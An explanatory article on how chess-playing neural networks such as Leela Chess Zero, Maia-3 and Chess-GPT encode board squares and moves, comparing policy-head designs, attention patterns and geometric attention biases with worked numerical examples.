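# How move-predicting neural networks represent board squares and moves across layers

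## What it means for a network to represent a square or a move

A neural network that plays chess takes a position as input and returns a score for every legal move. It computes these scores through many layers, each of which turns one large table of numbers into another. Nobody chooses what the tables in the middle layers represent. That develops as training adjusts the network until its final scores are good. A chess move takes a piece from one square to another, so an obvious thing to look for in the middle layers is information about those two squares.

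The networks differ in what they learn to predict. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, plays against itself using a search through possible continuations, and its network learns to predict how often the search visited each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), learned from online games between people and correctly predicts the player's move in 57.1% of test positions. Chess-GPT, from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), learned only to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time.

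### Naming a move

In the opening position, White can move a knight from g1, the origin square, to f3, the destination square. Given the position, these two squares are usually enough to identify the move, because a square never holds two pieces. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, but most of them match no possible move. Only 1,968 distinct moves are possible in UCI, the notation chess programs use to exchange moves.

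A few special moves need a convention. Castling moves two pieces at once, and programs write it as the king's two-square move. En passant, where a pawn captures an adjacent pawn that has just advanced two squares, is written as a diagonal pawn move. Promotion requires extra outputs because a pawn that goes from e7 to e8 must become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so four different moves share the same pair of squares. Monroe and colleagues supply these outputs by computing a separate adjustment for each of the four pieces.

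A chess move can also be described in two parts, which piece moves and what it does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver et al., 2017) used this description when it presented AlphaZero, the program on which Leela is modelled. AlphaZero's output has 73 entries for every square. *Exploring the Performance of Deep Residual Networks in Crazyhouse Chess* (2019) lists them: moves of up to seven squares in each of eight directions, eight knight jumps, and promotions to a piece other than a queen. Each entry gives the origin square directly, and the destination has to be worked out from the type of move. Ordinary chess notation instead gives the piece and the destination, as in "Nf3", so the reader has to work out the origin.

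*Learning to Play* (2026) describes a move in Go as the coordinate of a stone. Othello works the same way, because the player places a new piece and no piece leaves its square. Findings about Othello networks can therefore help explain how a network stores a board, but not whether it represents the square a piece leaves separately from the square it enters.

### One position, from input to move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a short puzzle as its running example. White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. These are the first, second and third moves, counting each player's turn separately.

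Leela's network receives the board as one list of numbers per square. Twelve of the numbers mark with a 1 or a 0 which piece is there. For d4, where the rook stands, the entry for "own rook" is 1 and the other eleven are 0. In the full version, further entries give the seven preceding positions, castling rights and a few counters, bringing the total to 112. Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy to work without the earlier positions. Another 64 numbers identify the location of d4 by marking every square that some piece could reach from it in one move, 35 squares in this case. A learned formula, the same for all squares, turns these 176 numbers into 768.

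That row of 768 numbers is an activation, the vector that the network holds at one place (here, one square) at one stage. Sandmann and colleagues point out that no information has passed between squares yet. The vector for d4 therefore reflects the rook but not the knight's position.

Fifteen layers follow, each with 24 attention heads that copy information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information it transfers. A small network then processes each square separately. Both steps add their results to the residual stream, a running vector that each square keeps from the first layer to the last. Through attention, the vector for h4 can gain information about a rook that is still on d4. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes the residual stream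 as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, which lets researchers trace a quantity back to the component that produced it. Leela rescales the vector after every addition, so the sum has to be corrected for that.

Two output heads use the 64 final vectors from the trunk, the shared part of the network. The value head combines all of them into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head gives each move a score, or logit, that depends only on the final vectors of the squares where the move starts and ends. For the knight's move to g6, these are the square the knight leaves and g6. The network then discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The knight move in the example has a probability of at least 50%, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that meet this condition.

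The design thus fixes where information is located at the input and output. The input format places the rook at d4, and the policy head computes a move's score from only two particular vectors. The design doesn't fix these locations in the layers between. Jenner and colleagues guessed that middle layers, like the output, keep information about a move on that move's squares, even when the move is two turns ahead. This guess is reasonable but needs separate evidence.

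### What one vector stands for

The network in the example is a square-token transformer, which keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares through every layer. Maia-3 is also a square-token transformer. It predicts how people of a given strength play, so each square's input also includes the two players' ratings, which take up 256 of its 352 numbers. This design is convenient for researchers because when they find something in a vector, they can immediately tell which square it belongs to.

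AlphaZero and the older Leela networks hold the board as a stack of eight-by-eight grids, called channels. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) describes an input of 39 such grids. One has a 1 wherever the first player has a pawn, while another has the same number in all 64 cells, the count of moves without progress. The networks' convolutional layers compute each cell of a new grid from the same cell and its neighbours in the old grids. A large convolutional Leela network that Monroe and colleagues use for comparison has 512 channels, and the 512 numbers for one cell look much like a square's vector. The main difference is that an attention head can carry information from a1 to h8 in one step, while convolution passes it across the board over several layers.

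Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, first runs a convolutional network and then treats each of the network's 64 output channels, rather than each square, as a token. This produces 64 vectors, the same number as there are squares, but each vector covers the whole board.

Language models trained on game records receive no board as input. Chess-GPT reads a game as a string of characters and keeps a vector of 512 numbers for each character. Othello-GPT, an earlier model by Li and colleagues, reads a list of moves and keeps one vector per move. The vector for the move "A4" corresponds to the point in the game when somebody played on A4, but it is easy to mistake for a vector of the square itself because Othello moves are named by their squares. The model may also have to store in that vector whatever it has computed about the other squares.

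### Readable, localised, used

The statement that a layer "represents" a square can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a layer represents a fact about the board if that fact can be recovered from the layer's activations. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations while the network stays frozen. For each layer of Chess-GPT, Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's, with each probe predicting which piece, if any, stood on one square. The best set was right for 99.6% of squares in games that neither the model nor the probes had seen in training. The same probes on a model with random weights still reached about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty or rarely change, so the evidence is the difference between the two accuracies.

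All 64 probes in a set read the same vector. Chess-GPT has no separate vector for the square e4, but a probe can still read the square's contents from the shared one.

To be localised, information must sit at the vector of the square it concerns. Testing this requires making the same measurement at that square and at the others. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons in BT4, a newer Leela transformer. It breaks the network's activations down into sparse features, which are directions that are active on few inputs and often have a nameable meaning. One feature in layer 0 is active exactly on the squares where an opposing knight stands, which is expected because the input already places the knight there. Another, in layer 14, is active on the destination square of the network's preferred move 99.2% of the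 times it is active. This is more informative because nothing in the input marks a destination, although the policy head is about to use information from that square.

Researchers sometimes assume localisation without checking it. Sandmann and colleagues write that the design of transformers encourages information about a token to stay at that token's position, and Jenner and colleagues found this to be typical of Leela. But the design doesn't guarantee it, because attention can copy information to other positions, so localisation has to be checked for each kind of fact and each layer.

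Neither a probe nor a map of active features can establish that the network uses the information to choose its move. To test that, researchers must intervene by changing the information inside the network while leaving the input alone, then see whether the move scores change. Karvonen's intervention on Chess-GPT showed that the model does use the board that the probes recover to choose its moves. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted its representation from the activations, while the written record of the game still implied that the piece was there. The share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from about 41% to 90% in the smaller of his two models and 92% in the larger.

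Changing a network's activity at a single square can be a convincing test because it checks both where the network represents information about that square and whether it uses that information. In one position, White's queen can give mate by capturing on h7. A black rook on f7 does not defend h7 because a black knight on g7 blocks its path. The network has a feature that is active on squares an opposing rook covers, including g7. When Lin and colleagues copied that activity from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, about what one would expect if the network now treated h7 as defended. This result comes from only one position.

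A network may use information even if removing it has little effect, because the network may hold copies. Lin and colleagues found features with similar functions in several layers, and removing any one of them barely changed the output. Information can also have a large effect without determining the final choice. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which some middle layer already favours the winning move but the finished network plays another. In one of them, a forced mate in two, cutting a single attention weight that carries information about the third move lowered the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%. This shows that the network was using the winning line even though it played a different move.

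### The present board, the next move and later moves

Representations of a square also differ in whether they concern the present board or a future move. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzle, the input contains the fact that a rook is on d4, but the network would have to work out that the rook will leave d4 on the third move. A probe that detects the rook on d4 therefore doesn't show that the network represents the later move. Karvonen's probes all concern the present board, the destination feature in BT4 concerns the move about to be played, and Jenner and colleagues look for moves after that.

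One square can have several of these roles. The knight lands on g6 in the first move, and the pawn lands there in the second. The first and second moves share a destination in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, compared with 47% of the larger collection they started from, because so many of the selected solutions sacrifice a piece. Any information a researcher finds on g6 might therefore relate to either move. The third move is easier to study here because h4 plays no part in the first two.

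"The move about to be played" is also ambiguous. It can mean the move that the network ranks highest, the objectively best move, or the move that a person made in the recorded game. Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only puzzles that Leela solves, where its top-ranked move is the best move. In Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles the two moves differ, so a layer can encode the squares of the best move even though the network then plays another.

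## How output heads turn activations into moves

The last layer of the trunk differs from the earlier ones because its output goes into a formula the designers chose. If that formula scores a move from two particular vectors, everything that separates a good move from a bad one must be in those two vectors by the end of the trunk. If it uses other vectors, the information must be in those instead.

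Most heads finish with softmax. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each legal move's score, then divides each result by the sum of these results to get the move's probability. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A move that scores 3 points more than another is about 20 times as probable.

### One list for all moves

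The simplest head has one output for each move in a numbered list of possible moves. *Otter* (2026) uses such a head in a network that predicts human moves. The network condenses the whole position into one vector of 256 numbers. The head expands them to 1,024 numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero, and computes each of 4,208 move scores as a weighted sum of the result. Researchers call such a head dense because every output has a weight for every input. With so many weights, the head holds 4.58 million of the network's 15.3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

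A dense head gives each move its own set of weights and has no built-in representation of squares. The same facts about the piece on a1 matter to both a1-d1 and a1-e1, but that connection has to be learned in training. The last layer must produce a vector from which weighted sums can pick out the right move, but it doesn't have to keep information about a1 in any particular place. In Otter, a1 no longer has a separate vector at that point.

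During training, an additional output in Otter predicts 141 yes-or-no properties of the move, including 64 for the origin square and 64 for the destination square. This directly trains Otter to make both squares recoverable from the 256 numbers. But the output scores the two squares separately, so it can't indicate which origin belongs with which destination.

A network can also represent each square separately and still output a single list of move scores. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer that receives the position as a text of 77 characters, including one for each square. One version, trained to imitate the moves of an expert program, has a single readout with 1,968 scores, one for each UCI move. Each move's label is its place in the alphabetical list of these moves, so the label for e2e4 has no useful arithmetic relation to e2 or e4. Information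 computed at the individual squares must reach the vector that this readout uses.

Another version in the same work takes a move as an extra input token and estimates how good that move is, so it has no move outputs. The token is a single label that covers both the origin and the destination. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the best result. Monroe and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 20 runs per position.

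The lists have different lengths mainly because of pawn promotion. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, counts 1,792 ordered pairs of squares that a queen or a knight could connect on an empty board. These pairs also cover the ordinary moves of every other piece. A pawn can reach the last rank in 22 ways, 8 by stepping forward and 14 by capturing diagonally. Braun gives each of these four additional labels, one per promotion piece, for a total of 1,880. Leela's list has 1,858 entries, according to *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which fits three additional labels per promotion, with the fourth piece using the ordinary pair. Both systems turn the board so that the player to move always advances in the same direction. UCI doesn't turn the board, so it needs 88 promotion labels for each color, for a total of 1,968.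 Otter has 4,208 outputs, more than the number of ordered pairs of squares, so many of them can never correspond to a chess move.

### A grid of origin squares

AlphaZero's head keeps the board's shape. It outputs 73 planes, each an eight-by-eight grid of scores for one type of move. In the plane for "three squares to the right", the cell for a1 holds the score of a1-d1. The planes have 4,672 cells in total, but only 1,858 describe a move that could occur, the same number as in Leela's list. The rest are useless. For example, a move of seven squares from e4 leaves the board in every direction.

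In its simplest form, the last step of such a head is

logit(s, m) = w_m · h_s + b_m

where h_s is the final vector of the origin square s, w_m is a set of weights for the move type m, and b_m is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The weights are the same for every square, so what training teaches the head about moves three squares to the right from a1 also applies from b1.

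For the move a1-d1, this formula uses the vector at a1 and ignores the one at d1. If an opposing bishop covers d1, the head can take that into account only if the trunk has already encoded it in the vector at a1. A final convolution with a three-by-three window could also use the squares next to a1, but d1 is three squares away. The last layer must therefore encode, at each piece's square, whatever matters about all the squares the piece could move to.

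*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* also tried a flat list of moves for chess and for shogi, a related Japanese game. The flat version trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same final results. Enough training can apparently make up for a head that ignores the board's geometry. For Go, where each stone is placed on a single point, the paper used a flat list of 361 points and a pass.

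### Scoring pairs of squares

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, introduced a head that uses the vectors of both squares. Its formula is

logit(s, t) = q(h_s) · k(h_t) / √d

Here s is the origin square, t is the destination square, and h_s and h_t are their final vectors. The function q converts h_s into an origin vector, and k converts h_t into a destination vector, each with d numbers. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because d is large. Since √d is fixed, dividing by it affects training but doesn't change which preferences the head can express.

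In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, a small first layer, the same for all squares, transforms each square's final vector of 768 numbers. Two different second layers then turn the result into an origin vector and a destination vector, also of 768 numbers each. Every square gets both because one piece could leave it and another could capture on it. The head takes the dot product of every origin vector with every destination vector and enters the results in a 64-by-64 table. The row for a1 contains the moves from a1, and the column for d1 contains the moves to d1. Since the two second layers differ, a1-d1 and d1-a1 generally get different scores.

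The policy head compares squares with nearly the same formula that attention heads use to set how much information to copy between squares. But an attention head applies the softmax to each row of scores separately, while the policy head applies it once to all legal moves, so raising the score of one piece's move lowers the probability of every other piece's moves.

Monroe and Chalmers give the trunk learned information about the relative positions of pairs of squares. They tried the same in the policy head and saw no gain, which they say is probably because the vectors have many more entries than the board has squares. The dot product therefore does not encode which squares are a knight's move apart, so any effect of this on a score has to come through the two vectors.

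Vectors of 64 or more numbers can produce any 64 × 64 table, so for a single position the formula allows any ranking of moves. It does restrict where the information is. Everything needed to score a1-d1 must be at a1 or d1 by the last layer, but the two squares can divide it in different ways. If each available destination can be reached by only one piece, the network could give all the origin squares the same origin vector and choose the move through the destination vectors alone. It could do the reverse if every piece has only one move. The formula alone doesn't show how a trained network divides the information, or whether the head affects where earlier layers keep it.

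### Two rooks and four moves

A small example shows why the head multiplies the two vectors instead of adding a score for each square. White has rooks on a1 and f1 with no pieces between them, so either rook can move to d1 or e1. Suppose moving the a-rook to d1 or the f-rook to e1 is good, but the other two moves are bad.

Let the origin vectors be (1, 0) for a1 and (0, 1) for f1, and the destination vectors (3, 0) for d1 and (0, 3) for e1. Leaving out the division by √d and all other moves, the head computes:

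| Move | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1-d1 | 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3 | 20.1 | 47.6% |
| a1-e1 | 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0 | 1 | 2.4% |
| f1-d1 | 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 | 2.4% |
| f1-e1 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 | 20.1 | 47.6% |

The two good moves together get about 95% of the probability. The a1 and f1 rooks each have a 50% probability of moving, and d1 and e1 each have a 50% probability of being the destination. Someone who knew only these four probabilities could not tell which moves the network prefers.

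A head that scores a move from square s to square t as a(s) + b(t), an origin score plus a destination score, can't reproduce this table. With such a head, the scores of a1-d1 and f1-e1 add up to a(a1) + b(d1) + a(f1) + b(e1), and so do the scores of a1-e1 and f1-d1. In the table, however, the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 0.

The closest an additive head can get to the probabilities in the table is 25% for each move. Researchers measure such a shortfall by cross-entropy, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct move. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. If the correct moves occur with the frequencies in the table, a head that gives those probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.88 nats, while the additive head has 1.39, about half a nat worse.

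Otter's additional outputs for the origin and destination have the same limitation, but its main head doesn't, because the four moves are separate entries in its list. AlphaZero's planes can also represent the preference, because a1-d1 and f1-d1 are in different cells of different planes, one for moves three squares to the right and the other for moves two squares to the left.

### Legality, promotion and castling

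The 64 × 64 table includes entries that make no sense in chess, such as a move from a1 to a1 or a move from an empty square. A chess program outside the network works out which moves are legal, and the head sets all other scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their probability zero. Monroe and Chalmers also do this during training because it makes training more stable. A high score for an illegal move then doesn't increase the loss, so training doesn't push that score down. The head needs the last layer to distinguish good legal moves from bad ones, but doesn't need it to represent which moves are legal. Before illegal moves are masked, they may have some of the highest scores in the table.

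To score a promotion, the from-to head takes the ordinary score for the pair of squares and adds an adjustment for the promotion piece, computed from the destination vector of the last-rank square. For example, the score for e7-e8 with promotion to a queen is the ordinary e7-e8 score plus the queen adjustment at e8.

This addition brings back a small version of the two-rook limitation. Suppose White can promote on e8 either by advancing a pawn from e7 or by capturing with a pawn from d7. The queen and knight adjustments at e8 are the same in both cases, so the head can't favour a queen for one pawn and a knight for the other. This should rarely matter, since the new piece attacks much the same squares wherever the pawn came from.

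Maia-3 treats castling as a two-square king move, so White's kingside castling is e1-g1. Braun's from-to head uses the king's square and the square of the player's own rook, so the same move is e1-h1. The vector that has to support castling as a destination is therefore at g1 in Maia-3 and at h1 in Braun's network. Researchers looking for destinations in a network's activations have to follow the convention of that network's head.

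### Producing a move in steps

A network can also produce a move in parts instead of scoring whole moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) trains language models on games in UCI notation, with each square as one token. The vocabulary has 77 entries: the 64 squares, six letters for pieces, four for promotions and three special markers. The moves e2e4, e7e5 and g1f3 become six tokens that alternate between origin and destination squares.

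Such a model first gives a probability to each possible origin. Once an origin is chosen, it becomes part of the input, and the model gives probabilities for the destination. The probability of the whole move is

P(s, t) = P(s) × P(t given s)

In the two-rook position, the first step gives 50% to a1 and 50% to f1. If the origin is a1, the second step should give 95.3% to d1 and 4.7% to e1. Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps gives the 47.6% and 2.4% in the table. Neither step compares all four moves at once, but the method works because the second step takes the origin as an input.

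The last layer therefore has to support a choice of origin square first and a choice of destination later. When the model chooses the origin, the layer's vector may already contain the destination, and a good choice probably depends on having considered some destinations, but the output doesn't require the model to identify one yet. Allie, a language model that Monroe and colleagues compare with Maia-3, predicts each complete move as one of 1,968 tokens, so it has to choose both squares in one step.

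Chess-GPT writes moves in standard notation one character at a time, so for "Nf3" it has to produce the piece, then the destination's column and then its row. The origin appears only when two pieces of the same kind can reach the same square, as in the rook example, where the moves to d1 are "Rad1" and "Rfd1". An "f" after "R" can therefore be either the column of the rook that moves or the start of a destination such as f2. A representation that helps predict this character could concern the origin square in one position and the destination in another.

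*VAM* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train language models to play chess, points out that standard notation can reveal something about a move's quality, because it may mark a check with "+" and a checkmate with "#". *VAM* therefore requires answers in UCI notation. It also counts badly formed or illegal answers as invalid, so the language model has to produce a legal move itself. A from-to head can give an illegal move any score because a program removes it afterwards.

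*Predicting Moves in Chess using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Barak Oshri and Nishith Khandwala, 2015), an early convolutional approach, used one network to choose which piece to move and others, specialised by type of piece, to choose where to move it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the best piece selector was 38.3% accurate. The move selectors were 56% accurate for knights, 52% for pawns, 47% for kings, 40% for bishops, 30% for rooks and 27% for queens. If these figures also hold when the first network picks the right piece, the complete move would be right about 21% of the time for knights and 10% for queens.

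The wiki suggests two reasons for the weaker results on bishops, rooks and queens. These pieces usually have more squares to choose from, and each network had only three convolutional layers with a three-by-three window. Three such layers carry information at most three squares, while a rook can move seven. The piece selector has to produce only the origin square and a separate network chooses the destination, so researchers would find no shared last layer that has to supply both. The program built from these networks drew 26 of 100 games against Sunfish, a small chess engine, and lost the others.

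### The heads compared on one trunk

Monroe and colleagues write that the from-to head makes their networks easier to interpret without a loss of performance. The ablations they report compare ways of encoding position and amounts of game history, but don't isolate the effect of the head. Braun directly compared dense, plane and from-to heads in work on an AlphaZero-style system that learned chess from its own games on one machine with eight graphics processors.

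For the main test, Braun kept the same design for the 128-channel convolutional trunk and changed the head. The dense head had 483,680 parameters and the from-to head had 50,048. On positions held out from training, the from-to head's cross-entropy was 0.0298 nats lower, so it gave the target moves about 3% more probability on average, for instance 41.2% where the dense head gave 40%. The gain is small but consistent across positions, with a 95% interval from 0.0285 to 0.0311 nats.

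The from-to head's parameter count, 50,048, equals three 128 × 128 matrices with their constants plus 512 weights for promotion. This fits Braun's description of a head that converts each square's 128 numbers into a new vector and then into an origin vector and a destination vector. The dense head first reduces the trunk's output, and its parameter count matches a reduction to four numbers per square, followed by 256 × 1,880 weights and a few thousand other parameters. If that is right, the dense head received far less information about each square. Some of the from-to head's advantage may then come from avoiding this bottleneck, and we can't tell from this comparison how much comes from pairing squares.

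The comparison still matters in practice because widening the dense head's input would make the head even larger. Braun also used the saved parameters to widen the trunk, which improved the fit by only another 0.0018 nats. That experiment covered three of the four combinations of head and trunk width, so it doesn't fully separate their effects. With the from-to head, the network processed about 1.9% fewer positions per second in batches of 512 and 9% fewer in batches of 64.

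The plane head did worse than a dense head in Braun's tests. After about 2,500 training steps, its cross-entropy on held-out positions was 2.1828 nats, compared with 2.0824 for the dense head, although the plane head was still improving faster. In a later trial with self-play, it learned more slowly and played worse, and Braun abandoned it. This seems to contradict AlphaZero's results, where the flat list trained more slowly. But a run of 2,500 steps is weak evidence of where the two heads would have ended up, and AlphaZero's two versions finished almost level, so neither result gives a strong reason to think that planes are better or worse than a list in the long run.

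Braun acknowledges that the interval for the from-to head describes only variation between positions. Retraining the same networks from different random starting weights could change the difference by an unknown amount. Most of the component experiments used one set of starting weights, a short continuation of training, or a fixed set of stored games. They also don't establish how much playing strength each component adds to the final system.

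The controlled result also comes from a convolutional trunk, whereas the networks that keep one vector per square throughout are transformers. When Braun replaced the dense head on a transformer trunk with a from-to head, the change coincided with an improvement of 0.1573 nats, about five times that of the controlled result. But Braun also moved the parameters freed by the smaller head into the trunk, so the new head may account for only part of the gain.

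## How squares exchange information inside the network

A from-to head scores a move using the vectors of its start and end squares, so by the end of the trunk those two vectors must reflect pieces all over the board. Each vector initially describes little more than its own square, so attention has to add information about the others.

### What a square's vector holds at the start

Leela's full input has 112 numbers for d4, where White's rook stands in the running example. Of these, 96 describe what occupies the square on the current board and the seven before it. Monroe and colleagues, who kept this format so their network would work with Leela's software, list the other 16. Eight mark which of these boards repeat an earlier position, four give the castling rights, one marks whether Black is to move, and one counts the turns since the last capture or pawn move. The last two are a constant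 0 and a constant 1, left over from convolutional networks, where they were meant to help detect the edge of the board.

These 16 numbers are the same on all 64 squares. The side to move also affects the other 96, because they describe the board from that player's point of view.

Past boards contain some information about moves. If Black has just played a pawn from e7 to e5, the vector for e7 records that a pawn stood there one turn ago, and the vector for e5 records that a pawn has just arrived. Neither vector contains the whole move. Jenner and colleagues removed the earlier boards because their experiments needed slightly altered positions, and inventing a matching history for each would have been much harder. They found that Leela's output usually depended little on the history, but in some positions it changed a lot for reasons they couldn't identify. History helps more in predicting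 human moves. A small version of Maia-3 matched the human move in 54.0% of positions using only the present board and in 55.4% using seven earlier boards as well. Increasing the history to 31 earlier boards brought no further gain.

The vector also has to identify its square. Leela's code for this is the 64 numbers for reachable squares. Jenner and colleagues think the code's exact form probably matters little, since the learned formula that follows can rearrange it. Monroe and Chalmers instead gave each square two sets of learned numbers. The network adds one set to the square's vector and multiplies the vector by the other. Maia-3's input contains no such code, so two squares that have stayed empty for eight positions have identical inputs. The attention biases described below have to supply their locations.

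Sandmann and colleagues tested how well Leela's network plays before its squares exchange information by passing the input vectors directly to the policy head, skipping all 15 layers. In a puzzle that requires a knight sacrifice, this version favoured queen moves, apparently because it favours the queen in general. Its Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, was 351, compared with 2268 for the complete network. The 351 rating overstates what single squares contain, because the policy head combines information from two squares and a separate program removes illegal moves.

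Some newer networks give each square information about the whole board at the start. *Transformer Progress* (2024), an account by Leela Chess Zero's developers, reports that the first attention layer seemed to contribute little. In BT3 and BT4, the developers therefore convert the 768 numbers that describe the pieces on all 64 squares into extra numbers for each square, and add these to the square's input. The network then played as if it were 15% larger, while taking 5% longer per position. In BT4, the vector for d4 can thus reflect the knight's position before any attention. If an early sparse feature that Lin and colleagues found in BT4 depends on distant squares, the input may be the reason.

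### Copying from one square to another

For every square, an attention head computes three short vectors from the square's activation: a query q, a key k and a value v. In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, each has 32 numbers. The head then computes what square i receives:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σ_m e^score(i, m)

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) × v_j

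Here d is 32, and the sums run over all 64 squares. When h4 receives information from d4, h4's query and d4's key determine how much it receives, and d4's value determines what it receives. The 64 weights for h4 add up to 1 and form one row of a 64-by-64 table. Every square can draw on every other, whereas in language models that write text, each token can draw only on earlier ones. Across all its heads and layers, the network computes about 1.5 million of these weights for one position.

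The outputs of the 24 heads together have 768 numbers, as many as the square's own vector. After another learned conversion, the layer adds them to that vector. Sandmann and colleagues give the complete rule for a layer, where h is the old vector:

h′ = LayerNorm(α h + attention(h))

h_new = LayerNorm(α h′ + MLP(h′))

LayerNorm is the rescaling step, MLP is the small network that processes each square separately, and α is about 2.34 in a network with 15 layers. Multiplying the old vector by 2.34 gives more weight to the information the square already holds than to the new contribution, although training can make the new contribution larger to compensate.

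Once the vector for h4 encodes that a rook stands on d4, the next layer can copy this information from h4's vector to another square's vector without using d4's. By the middle of the network, a square's vector may therefore hold information about many other squares.

### Biases for the geometry of chess

The attention formula does not use location. If two squares had identical vectors, a head would give them equal weight wherever they were on the board. Networks for text and images often compensate by reducing the weight between distant tokens. But distance is a poor measure of relevance in chess, where a rook on a1 may matter more to a8 than to b2.

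Leela's developers first added a learned number, or bias, to the score of each pair of squares, with a separate table for every head. They report that the network then played as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed.

An invented example shows how a bias works together with the dot product. White has rooks on d4 and a1, and h4 is the receiving square. Suppose the dot product gives a score of 2 to squares with a white rook and 0 to the rest, while the bias gives 3 to the 14 squares on h4's rank and file and 0 to the rest. The weights are then:

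| Square that h4 draws on | Dot product only | Bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| d4, a rook on h4's rank | 9.6% | 6.1% | 31.9% |
| a1, a rook on neither line | 9.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Each of the other 13 squares on h4's rank and file | 1.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Each of the remaining 49 squares | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The dot product alone can't separate the two rooks, and the bias doesn't distinguish d4 from the empty squares around it. Adding the two scores multiplies their effects, so d4 gets the most attention.

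A fixed bias would still favour d4 if a pawn on f4 blocked the rook's path. Leela's developers wanted the bias to depend on the position, with weaker connections between distant squares when pawns block the board and stronger ones when it is open. Their solution, smolgen, condenses all 64 vectors into a summary of 256 numbers and uses it to generate a table of biases for each head. The developers report that smolgen made the network perform as if it were another 50% larger, but also made it about 10% slower. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied uses smolgen.

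Geometric Attention Bias, or GAB, in Maia-3 follows essentially the same steps. The function that computes it in Monroe and colleagues' pseudocode is called "sm_bias". In the largest Maia-3 model, with 32 heads per layer, it works as follows:

1. Reduce each square's 1,024 numbers to 32 and join the results into one list of 2,048 numbers.
2. Convert this list into 128 numbers that summarise the board.
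3. Convert the summary into 128 mixing weights for each head.
4. Use a head's weights to mix 128 template tables, each 64 by 64, into a single table of biases.
5. Add this table to the head's dot-product scores before the softmax.

The second and third steps also include a nonlinear function and a normalisation. The fourth amounts to

B_h(i, j) = Σ_k c_h,k × T_k(i, j)

where T_k is the k-th template and c_h,k is its weight in head h. Training fixes the templates, which all layers share, so only the mixing weights depend on the position. One template might, for example, connect squares a rook's move apart and another squares a king's move apart, although nothing forces the templates to be this tidy.

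Monroe and colleagues compared GAB with two simpler methods in small networks trained on Leela's games. One adds a learned vector to each square. The other, a relative bias, uses the same number for every pair of squares with the same horizontal and vertical displacement. The networks' preferred move matched the training target in 56.6% of positions with the learned vectors, 57.5% with the relative bias and 58.5% with GAB. The GAB network was slightly larger, but a GAB network with about a third fewer parameters than the first still reached 57.0%. In predicting human moves, the relative bias did not improve on the learned vectors, while GAB raised accuracy from 54.7% to 55.4%.

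These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from adapting the biases to the position, because GAB also allows a different bias for every pair of squares. Monroe and Chalmers gave every pair learned vectors that don't depend on the position, and these also beat a relative bias by about one percentage point, 59.3% to 58.2%. The two works trained their networks differently, so the similar gains are only suggestive. The developers' report that smolgen improved on a fixed table is better evidence for adapting the biases, but they give only a rough estimate of the gain.

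### Heads that follow piece movement

In many attention heads, a square receives information mainly from the squares that a particular type of piece could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the 360 in Leela's network. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. Through a knight head, a square can receive information about knights that could jump to it, or a knight's square can receive information about what stands on the squares the knight could reach.

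The 78 heads make up about 22% of the total, whereas Monroe and Chalmers write that most heads in their largest network follow the movement of a piece, and Leela's developers write the same of BT4. The 22% may be lower partly because Jenner and colleagues list only three kinds of piece, while the other two accounts include kings. But the networks also differ, and all three accounts rely on people recognising a pattern by eye. The count of 78 is best read as evidence that such heads are common.

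Monroe and Chalmers also described heads with other patterns in their 2024 network (layers numbered from 1). A head in layer 1 always draws on the square of the opponent's queen. Another, in layer 2, draws on squares of the same colour as the receiving square, which they suggest might help assess how freely bishops can move. A head in layer 15 gives roughly equal weight to all the opponent's pieces, and they suggest this might help estimate material or the stage of the game. They didn't test either idea.

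Another head, in layer 11, takes information from pieces that can move to the receiving square. Monroe and Chalmers found such heads in networks of different sizes, always in the second half of the layers. This makes sense if these heads depend on earlier layers to compute how the pieces can move.

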